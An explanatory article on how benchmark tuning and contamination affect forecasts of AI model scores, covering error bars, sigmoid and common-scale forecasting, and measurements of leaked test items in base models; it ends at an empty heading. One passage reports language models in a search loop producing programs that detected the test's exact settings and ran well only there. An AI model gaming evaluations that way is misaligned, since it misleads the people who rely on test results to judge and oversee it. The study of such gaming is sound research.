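# Whether Past Benchmark Scores Predict New AI Models When Developers Tune Against the Benchmarks

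## Benchmark scores, tuning, and what a forecast is about

An artificial intelligence benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters fit a trend to those scores and extend it to future models. But developers also use the same benchmarks while they build a model, to decide what to train it on and which version to release. Rising scores can therefore come from growing ability, growing skill at the particular test, or both. Extending the trend does not separate these causes, and whether that matters depends on what the forecaster wants to predict.

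### What a score is

Benchmarks grew out of a practice much older than language models, in which machine-learning researchers split their data into a training set and a test set. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), researchers may do anything they like with the training set, and they use the test set to rank the resulting models. The test set has to stay out of training because it stands in for examples nobody has seen yet. In statistical terms, the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain, the quantity of interest is the expected error on a random future example, and the average error over a test set estimates it by sampling. Many benchmarks for language models are little more than a test set whose questions and answers are posted on the web, where developers also gather much of their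 training text.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems, the task is to give short answers to the problems, the metric is an exact match with the reference answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A benchmark score measures performance on the task, but people mostly quote it as evidence about the phenomenon.

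The score itself is usually the share of correct answers, and a share computed from a finite list of questions is uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the n questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If a model answers a share p of them correctly, the standard error of the score (roughly, its typical distance from what the model would get on the whole population) is

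√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, this gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Two models near 80%, each tested on its own draw of 500 questions, would have to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question generally lowers that threshold.

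The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many are not. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so a forecaster often has to calculate the error bars.

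### How tuning gets into a score

Tuning against a benchmark means using knowledge about the benchmark in training, selection or reporting in a way that raises the score.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items or answers in a model's training data, by intent or by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a clear case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model, which is one that has been through only the first and most general stage of training. Given a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, the model answered it and then wrote out the next test questions in order, with their options and correct answers, though none of those questions were in its input.

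Training on the test task means preparing a model for the format or kind of task a benchmark uses, without training it on the benchmark's test items. The term comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025). One of the paper's examples is StableLM 2, whose developer rewrote some of the general training text to look more like question answering. A model trained on many questions with lettered options will do better on a multiple-choice exam, whichever questions the exam contains.

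Selection on a reused test set needs no special training data. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page for students, describes a researcher whose method gets 64% on 100 test items while an existing method gets 68%. The researcher then notices a setting to change. If there are ten settings to try and none is really better than the original, one may well score above 68% by luck, because the standard error on 100 items is nearly 5 points, and the researcher will report that one in the paper. Developers face the same temptation to pick the highest score when they choose among prompts, data mixtures and saved versions of a model, and when they choose which results to report.

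The boundaries between these routes are not sharp. A close paraphrase of a test question falls somewhere between contamination and practice for the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which classifies leaks by where the test information enters, puts near-duplicates in a separate class because a search for matching text does not catch them. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures by comparing the benchmark results of different options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues classify this as training on the test task, but it is also selection.

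None of it requires anyone to cheat. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and Bean and colleagues expect contamination even where developers act in good faith. Selection can do its work with no intent behind it. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models propose faster versions of small programs for graphics processors, inside a search loop that promoted the winners. No prompt asked the models to game the test. Even so, 16 of the 53 wins did not carry over to configurations outside the test. Some winning programs checked for the exact settings that the test used, ran fast on those, and were slow or silently wrong on the rest. (Not all 16 were of this sort. Gallego grades some as ordinary overfitting and some as benign.)

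Tuning can also build real skill. A base model learns to predict the next word of a text, but people want answers to questions, and training the model to give them raises benchmark scores and makes it more useful. A developer who adds thousands of bug-fixing exercises to get a good benchmark score for a launch post may also make the model better at fixing bugs.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested open models whose developers had trained them on worked solutions in the style of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python software projects. The test used other coding tasks in Django, the project that supplies 46% of the items in SWE-bench Verified. The extra training brought little or no gain on these tasks. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and had none of the tools that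 such models normally work with, so the result does not establish whether the same is true of the largest commercial systems. It does show that training aimed at a benchmark cannot be assumed to improve performance on other coding tasks.

Outsiders rarely know how much tuning a developer did, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) classifies a benchmark as "optimized for" if at least one frontier laboratory (one whose models perform at or near the best of the day) has reported a score on it. This rule includes MMLU and GSM8K but excludes SimpleBench and GeoBench. It is crude, since a laboratory can report a score on a test it never trained for or train for a test it never reports, but it does identify benchmarks that laboratories have an incentive to tune for.

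### Three things a forecast can be about

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, borrow a rule from clinical trials that a study should first define exactly what it is trying to estimate. They give examples in which common evaluation methods rank competing models in the wrong order with high probability, even when the models differ a lot. Forecasts should also define what they are estimating. "The next model will reach 80%" can mean its score on the same public benchmark questions, its score on unseen questions of the same kind, or, as shorthand, its progress at the work the benchmark stands for, such as fixing faults in a company's software.

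The public score and the score on unseen items differ even when nobody has tuned against the benchmark. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The agency's announcement, *New Report*, explains that the two have different error bars. The simple formula above suits generalized accuracy but gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Because the benchmark's list of questions is fixed, there is no uncertainty from the choice of questions, only from the model's inconsistency between attempts. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed list even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions is weak.

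Using a benchmark score to forecast performance at the work raises the question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles they reviewed offered evidence about construct validity. A benchmark can lack it even when no developer has tuned against the benchmark. In one of their examples, questions from an exam that forbids calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. The problem seems to affect agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In comments to NIST, Princeton University researchers cite a growing number of field reports of a gap between agents' benchmark performance and their results in deployment. The researchers' own tests of 14 models tend to support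 those reports, though they call the findings preliminary.

An invented example shows how the three targets can differ. A company has released models A and B, and a forecaster wants to predict model C's results. The public benchmark consists of 500 short bug reports. A university keeps 500 more of the same kind that no developer has seen, and a software firm records how often its engineers accept the models' fixes to its own code. In each row, the forecaster predicts C's result by extending a straight line through the results for A and B.

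| | Model A | Model B | Forecast for C | Result for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 62% | 71% | 80% | 80% |
| Unseen items of the same kind | 61% | 69% | 77% | 73% |
| Fixes that engineers accept | 40% | 48% | 56% | 48% |

The company trained C heavily on short bug reports in the benchmark's layout, and some of the public test items slipped into the training data. The forecast of C's public score is exactly right, but the forecast of the engineers' verdict is off by 8 points, and C is no better than B at the firm's work. In practice, the forecaster usually has only the top row and would take the result as proof that the method is good.

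### The parts of a score

It helps to write a score as a sum:

score = ability as this benchmark measures it + tuning gain + noise

Noise covers chance variation in which questions are chosen and in how the model answers them. Tuning gain is the part of the score that tuning added without improving the ability of interest. If tuning also improved that ability, the improvement counts in the ability term.

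The size of the tuning gain therefore depends on which ability the forecaster cares about. Noise aside, the public score rose by 9 points from B to C. Four of those points came from practice with the layout, which raised the score on unseen items by the same amount, and the other five came from leaked questions. The tuning gain thus grew by 5 points for a forecaster interested in unseen items, but by all 9 for one interested in the firm's work, because the engineers saw no improvement.

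*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, uses the term "benchmark optimization" for nearly the same concept. It means gains in reported performance that come from benchmark-specific artifacts rather than better transcription. The researchers found that many of the highest-scoring systems on two public benchmarks tended to reproduce the benchmark's own transcript even where the audio contradicted it. The slang term "benchmaxxing" is best avoided because writers disagree about its meaning. The speech-recognition researchers use it for these gains, while *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses it for any optimization toward a benchmark without training on its test items.

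Nobody can separate ability from tuning gain using one public score. A score of 80% could reflect an ability of 80 and no tuning gain, or an ability of 71 and a gain of 9. More questions do not help, because they reduce only the noise. A confidence interval does not help either. It covers sampling error on the assumption that the benchmark's questions are like questions outside it, and that assumption fails for a model tuned against the benchmark. Shibaev and colleagues reach the same conclusion from practice. A high SWE-bench Verified score, they report, may reflect skill that transfers, skill confined to that family of tasks, inadvertent fitting to the format, contamination, or a mixture, and they know of no standard way to tell which.

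Telling them apart requires a second measurement. A held-out test uses items that developers could not have seen, or received scores on, before the evaluation. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, includes one in its contests, as Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) describe. Entrants repeatedly check their progress on one set of items, which determines a public ranking, and the organizers use a separate set only once, to decide the final ranking. A current NIST program (2026) similarly runs volunteered models on blind data in a sequestered environment. In the invented case, the university's 500 items are the held-out test. C scores 73% on them and 80% on the public benchmark, a public-private gap of 7 points, compared with 2 points for B.

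A hindcast, also called a backtest, checks a forecasting method. The forecaster uses only the data available at some past date to predict the scores of models that came out later, then compares the predictions with the scores those models received. If the comparison uses public scores, the hindcast tests only how well the method forecasts public scores, and the straight line through A and B would pass without an error.

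## Forecasting the scores of models not yet released

Outsiders have no benchmark scores for an unreleased model and know little else about it. They can guess its release date and sometimes how much computing power was used to train it. To forecast its score, they have only one of these two estimates and the results of earlier models to work from.

### From compute or a date to a score

Early forecasts relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's results to extrapolate how later models would score on a few language tests. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict aggregate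 performance but not performance on individual tasks.

Compute figures need a correction, because developers often train a small model on far more text than would be efficient, to make it cheap to run afterwards. Owen's correction, which Pimpale and colleagues also use, relies on a published formula for a language model's loss (its average error in predicting text):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The forecaster calculates the loss from the model's actual N and D, finds the N and D that would reach the same loss with the least compute, and counts that smaller amount as the model's compute.

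Compute has since become less useful for forecasting. Most frontier developers no longer publish how much they use, and the corrected figure covers only pre-training. It leaves out later training and the compute used to produce an answer, which became important with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Release dates are public, but they are only a proxy for bigger budgets and better algorithms. A forecast from dates therefore assumes that the two together will keep advancing at their past pace.

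With either input, the one-step method fits a single S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to past scores:

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y is the score as a fraction, x is the release date or the logarithm of compute, and the forecaster chooses a and b to fit the data. The curve is a straight line on the logit scale, log(y/(1 − y)). Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 20% one year and 50% the next. A straight line through the raw scores gives 80% for the third year and an impossible 110% for the fourth. On the logit scale the score rose from −1.39 to 0, so a straight line gives 1.39 and 2.77 for the next two years, which convert back to 80% and 94%.

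Pimpale and colleagues fit this curve only to frontier models. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model had beaten it or, when the input is compute, if no model trained with less compute had beaten it. Their curve therefore forecasts the score of the best model at a given time, not of a typical one.

The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but scores on real benchmarks often have a narrower range. Guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the answer key can hold even a perfect model below 100%. Worse, the curve is almost flat at the bottom, so small differences between low scores can change the forecast a lot. If the best score was 1% last year and 2% this year, the formula predicts 25% four years from now. If this year's score was 3%, it predicts 73%, and the extra point could easily be luck. Forecasts for a new and very hard benchmark deserve little trust until models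 start to make real progress on it.

### Going through a general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which suggests estimating a general ability first and the score second. In the two-step method, a straight line takes the forecaster from the date or log compute x to an ability z, and a sigmoid then goes from ability to the score:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Pimpale and colleagues fit the line only to frontier models, as before, but fit the sigmoid to every model in the data because they expect a given ability to produce the same score whether or not the model was at the frontier. Including every model gives them many more points for the curve.

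The forecasts use two measures of ability. The first principal component, or PC-1, is a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The Elo rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A higher rating means that a model wins more of its comparisons. PC-1 stops rising once models reach the top scores on its benchmarks, whereas Elo has no upper limit. But an Elo rating only measures a model relative to the others in the pool, which changes over time.

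The extra step assumes that ability will keep rising in a straight line and that a single number is enough to predict the score. In past data, both measures of ability rose almost linearly, with an R² of at least 0.91 against date and against compute (an R² of 1 would be a perfect line). The method also assumes that the relationship between ability and benchmark score will be the same for future models as for past ones. Tuning a model for one benchmark breaks that assumption, because the model then scores higher than its general ability would predict.

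### A backtest on 38 models

To find out which method works best, Pimpale and colleagues ran hindcasts on 38 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for models that anyone can download. The six benchmarks were IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied hard tasks), MATH Level 5 (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning in several steps) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU). They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each group after the oldest, they fitted each method on all the earlier groups and predicted the group's scores.

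They first tested how well each measure predicts scores when its value for the new model is already known. The root mean square error (RMSE), a typical miss that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.068 (about 7 percentage points) for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for log compute and 0.146 for release date. The two ability measures, PC-1 and Elo, had the smallest errors, but nobody can compute them for a model that does not exist yet. PC-1 came from the new model's own scores on the other five benchmarks, so this test gives little evidence about forecasting before release.

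The full test started from the date or compute alone and counted errors only on frontier models:

| Route to the score | From log compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Predicting PC-1 from the date, and then the score from PC-1, worked best. Using Elo instead of PC-1 came second. But adding an intermediate step does not always help, since predicting from compute through Elo gave by far the worst result.

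These numbers come from very few models. Based on the rounded scores that Pimpale and colleagues list, nine of the 38 models are on the date frontier for MMLU-Pro. Five of those were in the oldest group, which was used only for fitting, so the MMLU-Pro part of the test relies on four models. Adding or removing one model could change the ranking of the methods, and the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 is too small to take seriously.

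The test was also fairly easy. After the oldest group, the record on MMLU-Pro went from 41% to 45%, 52%, 54% and 56%, so a forecaster who predicted that each new record would equal the last one would have missed by 2 to 7 points. On GPQA, all 38 scores lie between 23% and 38%, so a constant guess of 30% would have missed by at most 8 points. Pimpale and colleagues do not compare their methods with such baselines, so it's hard to say whether an average error of 8 or 9 points is good. Some of the data also look odd. Qwen2.5-72B, which has the highest Elo rating of the 38 models, scored 1% on MATH Level 5, while the far smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 19%, probably because of a fault in how answers were extracted for the leaderboard.

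The backtest's outcomes were all public benchmark scores, so the results are evidence only about forecasts of public scores. The hindcasts would look just as accurate if developers tuned the later models as much as the earlier ones.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks by predicting Elo from release date and benchmark scores from Elo. They chose Elo over PC-1 because almost every frontier model has a rating. For SWE-bench Verified, they made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% and 87%, which a later section compares with actual results. The 54% forecast assumes a simple agent with a command line, Python and a file editor. The 87% forecast also includes the best results on public leaderboards, where teams design the software around the model for the benchmark, for example by writing separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet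 scored about 33% with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one. Because the higher forecast includes this tuning by design, it is suitable for predicting leaderboard scores but not the results a company would get with an ordinary setup.

On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts for the same month were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research, Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match the human expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is reasonable given so little data. The backtest had used question-and-answer benchmarks and test windows as short as two months, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

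### One scale for models and benchmarks

Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years. Early models score near zero, later ones near the maximum, and only in between does the score separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at the institute Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, joins many benchmarks into one long scale. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

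C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, measured in the same units. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how fast the score rises as capability grows, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks.

The researchers estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores fill only about a fifth of the full table, but that is enough if the benchmarks share models. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, because predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve the slopes. The researchers fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older common-sense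 test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

This estimate does not use dates, so the forecast comes from a straight line fitted afterwards to the capabilities of models that were the best at their release. Capability along this line rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 2, GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, would score 33%, and a frontier model a year later, at 3.2, would score 60%. The researchers warn that when a benchmark depends on a special skill, it may be better to extrapolate from that benchmark's own past scores.

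They tested the method with a forecast from September 2024, a date they chose to be difficult because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, arrived just then. The forecast would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Here too, the outcome was a number computed from public scores. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted, the yearly gain stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered it to 0.42, so the estimate also depends on the starting year. They also used simulated data to test whether the method could detect sudden accelerations. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration.

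Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In data from 1 September 2026, the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier and other non-reasoning models. These trends are fitted to 13 reasoning models and 10 non-reasoning models. Extending the reasoning trend to 1 January 2027 gives a forecast score of 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

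The interval includes uncertainty in the scores and the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the line will continue. For example, the line for non-reasoning models gives about 138 when extended to August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, scored 150. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no way to choose the right line, because the data couldn't be split into reasoning and non-reasoning models before reasoning models existed.

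The new line did well at first. It gives 165 to 166 for September, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Epoch had collected the data, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For early November the line gives 168, with an interval that ends at about 174. These comparisons are approximate because the index changes. According to Globaia, a site that charts it, Epoch refits everything as new results arrive, and old scores can shift by a few points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change in the statistical model, meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates.

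Lee's breakdown also shows that a model with a higher overall score can be weaker in a particular domain. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 and scored 170 on mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A forecaster who used the overall index to predict a coding benchmark would have put the two models in the wrong order.

### Do the units mean anything?

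A benchmark score counts how many tasks a model solved from a set that people chose, and it has no natural unit. The slope of such a line therefore depends on the choice of tasks and may not measure the speed of AI progress.

A benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks can make steady progress look as if it is speeding up or slowing down. Suppose that ability grows by the same amount every year, and that each year's model can solve one more level of difficulty. Two benchmarks each have 100 tasks. The first has 10 tasks at the easiest level, 20 at the next and 40 at the third, so successive models score 10%, 30% and 70%, and progress seems to speed up. The second has 40, 20 and 10 tasks at those levels, so the same models score 40%, 60% and 70%, and progress seems to slow down. Both benchmarks still rank the models correctly. A sudden jump in score is also ambiguous, because it can come from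 a broad improvement or from one new skill that applies to sixty similar problems.

Putting both benchmarks in the example on a common scale fixes part of this problem. A model could then account for the difference in their mix of tasks and would no longer treat a benchmark's ceiling as a slowdown. The numbers Epoch chose for its two reference models, 130 and 150, don't affect the ratio between the gains. Other numbers could have changed the gains of 14 and 6 points a year, but the first would still have been a bit more than twice the second.

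That ratio depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Replacing each capability C with e^C would keep the models in the same order but turn steady progress into acceleration. The data provide evidence against such a change, because the S-curve would then fit many benchmarks badly. They don't establish that the S-curve is the right one, though, since in tests of the common scale, straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, and developers of new benchmarks tend to aim at whatever current models find hard. Dropping benchmarks at random cannot correct for kinds of task that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

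The choice of scale affects forecasts as well as descriptions, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. In the earlier example, the same two scores, 20% and 50%, led to a fourth-year forecast of 110% on one scale and 94% on the other.

Natural units such as hours help because they mean the same thing to everyone, but whether progress is accelerating still depends on the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon goes from one hour to two, four and eight, it accelerates in hours but rises steadily on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* used logarithms to get a roughly straight line. On that scale, acceleration means growth faster than the earlier exponential trend,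 which is a much stronger claim than acceleration in hours.

Even a perfect scale for benchmarks would not measure practical work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating METR's time horizon with ECI scores greatly overestimates the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where he says work is messier than any automatically graded task. Data from two companies is narrow evidence, but unlike benchmark scores, however they are refitted, it is about real work.

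Putting benchmarks on a common scale does not remove the effect of tuning. If developers tune against most of the benchmarks in the index, the gain raises the capability estimates and affects the trend. The researchers looked for this effect by estimating capabilities twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that frontier laboratories report and once from ten that they don't. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the test did not establish a gain from tuning. It also could not rule one out, because there were so few benchmarks and because it could not detect tuning that raised scores on both sets equally.

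## Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the most concrete form of tuning, because a researcher with the training data can check whether it contains a test question. It is much harder to find out how many points the question added to a score, which is what affects a forecast.

### How test items get in

Benchmark questions end up in the web text that developers train on for several reasons. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for exact strings and used it to look for test items from 24 benchmarks in large collections of web text. Some items were already on the web when the benchmark's makers collected them, as with SWE-bench and AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. GSM8K problems turned up in online quizzes and in other benchmarks that had borrowed them, and papers and blog posts quoted questions from GPQA as examples.

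Xu and colleagues split each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared in the collection. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered set of web pages for training language models, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty. The figure was 32.6% for ARC-Challenge (school science) and 40.1% for SQuAD (reading comprehension), but only 0.2% for GSM8K and zero for GPQA and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The search covered only the questions, so a language model then checked whether the matches also included the answers. For 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline, the page contained the question and the correct answer exactly as they appear in the benchmark. For another 10.9%, the page contained the question without the answer.

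Filtering the web for quality can raise these shares. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, examined the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and found that the classifiers developers use to select good text tend to score leaked test items very highly. They do so because a clearly worded question followed by a correct answer looks like excellent teaching material. A developer who keeps only the best-rated pages may therefore concentrate test items without knowing it.

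Later stages of training use smaller collections of exercises with answers, and test items can get into these through copying. *BAITBENCH* cites earlier work on datasets derived from benchmarks, which carry the benchmarks' content without matching it word for word. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on a family of Nvidia models, reports a check of training data against about thirty benchmarks. The check found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems), about 15% of the items in two other benchmarks, and 1,254 questions from MMLU-Pro, about a tenth of that test. Xu and colleagues found no more than 7.8% of MATH-500 in any of their collections. Part of the difference may come from Nvidia's wider definition of a match. Nvidia instructs a language-model judge to count training problems that share only the method of solution with the test question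 and use different numbers.

Developers also train models on exercises written by other models. If the model writing the exercises has memorised a benchmark, it can include test questions, reworded or not, even if the developer never downloaded the test set. Some developers add test sets on purpose. Godey and colleagues did so openly, as an experiment described below, but a developer who did it to win a ranking would have no reason to disclose it.

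An agent with web access can look up the answers during the test, even if they never leaked into its training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this search-time contamination. It can raise scores even on a benchmark that was clean when its makers built it.

### From exposure to points

A leaked question adds to the score only if the model gets it right and would otherwise have got it wrong. The resulting rise in the score, or inflation, is

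inflation = e × (s₁ − s₀)

where e is the share of the benchmark's items that leaked, s₁ is the share of those leaked items that the model answers correctly, and s₀ is the share of them that it would have answered correctly without having seen them.

Test questions in the training data don't inflate a model's score if the model saw them once among trillions of words and forgot them. They also add little if the model could have solved them anyway, so the same training data can inflate a weak model's score far more than a strong one's. For example, DCLM-baseline contains 27.7% of MMLU's questions. A model that would get 85% of those questions right on its own can gain at most 0.277 × 0.15, or about 4 percentage points, even if it memorised every one. For a model that would get 45% right, the maximum is about 15 points.

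Measuring s₀ directly would require training the same model again without the leaked items, which outsiders cannot do and developers rarely have a reason to pay for. Researchers instead estimate it from the items that did not leak, or deliberately contaminate a small model and compare it with a clean copy.

### Four base models that anyone can test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by Yiwei Qin and colleagues (November 2026), looks for leaked test questions without access to the training data. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a test question, and they cut it off once it has answered. Qin and colleagues let four public base models keep writing after the answer and compared the output with the test set, excluding the current question and the solved examples so that nothing in the input could count as a match.

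An item the model generated counted as a match only if it contained the complete question, all the answer options or the accompanying passage, and the reference answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing did not matter, but a paraphrase did not count, nor did a correct program that differed from the reference program.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 85.4% of OpenBookQA (elementary science), 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA in this way. In one HumanEval problem, it reproduced a typo from the original, "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the same typo, and 73.8% of HumanEval overall. This is hard to explain unless both models were trained on the test file or a copy of it. Xu and colleagues had found almost none of HumanEval in their web collections, so the test text may have come from collections of code or exercises. However, an exact search can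 also miss code whose spacing has changed.

Qin and colleagues then gave the models zero credit for every item they had reproduced and recalculated the averages over the 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Ordinary average | Average with leaked items at zero | Change | Share of HumanEval reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | −16.62 | 96.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | −4.98 | 73.8% |
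| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | −1.31 | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | −1.47 | 9.1% |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, and the two models that had ranked highest ended up below the two that had ranked lowest. Hy3 and DeepSeek had small losses, and over a third of each came from WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence can write the other without having seen it before, and Qin and colleagues warn that these matches are not evidence of leakage. The average still includes them, so it overstates both models' losses.

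The strict rule misses many questions that a model can reproduce. HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and, in some versions, different reference programs. ERNIE wrote out the problem text of 98.8% of them, but only 6.1% counted as leaked, because the programs it had memorised were mostly those from the original HumanEval. On GPQA it reproduced 44.6% of the questions but only 34.6% with all the options and the right answer. If reproducing the question alone counts as a match, ERNIE's average falls to 60.93. The test also detects only what the model recites. A model may have learned an answer without writing out the question, or may stop reciting before it reaches an item. Qin and colleagues say that a result of zero does not establish that the training data were clean.

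Zero credit, by contrast, understates a model's ability. It sets s₀ to 0 in the formula above, as if the model could not have solved any leaked problem on its own. With zero credit, ERNIE scores 17% on GSM8K, which is implausibly low as an estimate of its real ability at grade-school arithmetic. The other three models, which reproduced at most about 5% of the benchmark, score between 72% and 85% under ordinary scoring.

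The published percentages allow a fairer estimate, because they imply how ERNIE did on the items it reproduced and on the rest:

| Benchmark | Items reproduced | Ordinary score | Score with zero credit | Correct on reproduced items | Correct on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.9% | 80.6% | 92% | 87% |
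| GPQA | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

If the remaining items are clean and equally hard, the last column is what ERNIE would have scored without the leak. That puts the inflation at about 1 point on OpenBookQA, 5 on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA. GPQA had less than half as much exposure as GSM8K but nearly twice the inflation, because its questions are hard enough that a remembered answer makes a difference. The other three models score between 48% and 51% on GPQA, so ERNIE's whole lead there seems to come from the leaked questions. (The GSM8K estimate is shakier, since only about 260 problems remain and the 6-point difference is not much larger than its margin of error.)

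The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives ERNIE an average of about 84, only a point below its ordinary score and still the highest of the four. So its fall from first to last depends on the choice of zero credit. But 84 is probably too high, because the remaining items aren't all clean. Only six HumanEval problems are left, and ERNIE solves all of them. On MBPP, another set of short programs, it gets 92% of the remaining items right, while the other models score 72% to 77% overall. ERNIE may be better at these items, or the test may have missed more leaks. Its uncontaminated average is probably between 69 and 84, a much wider range than the 7 points between the best and worst ordinary averages.

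### Hidden tests in an agent benchmark

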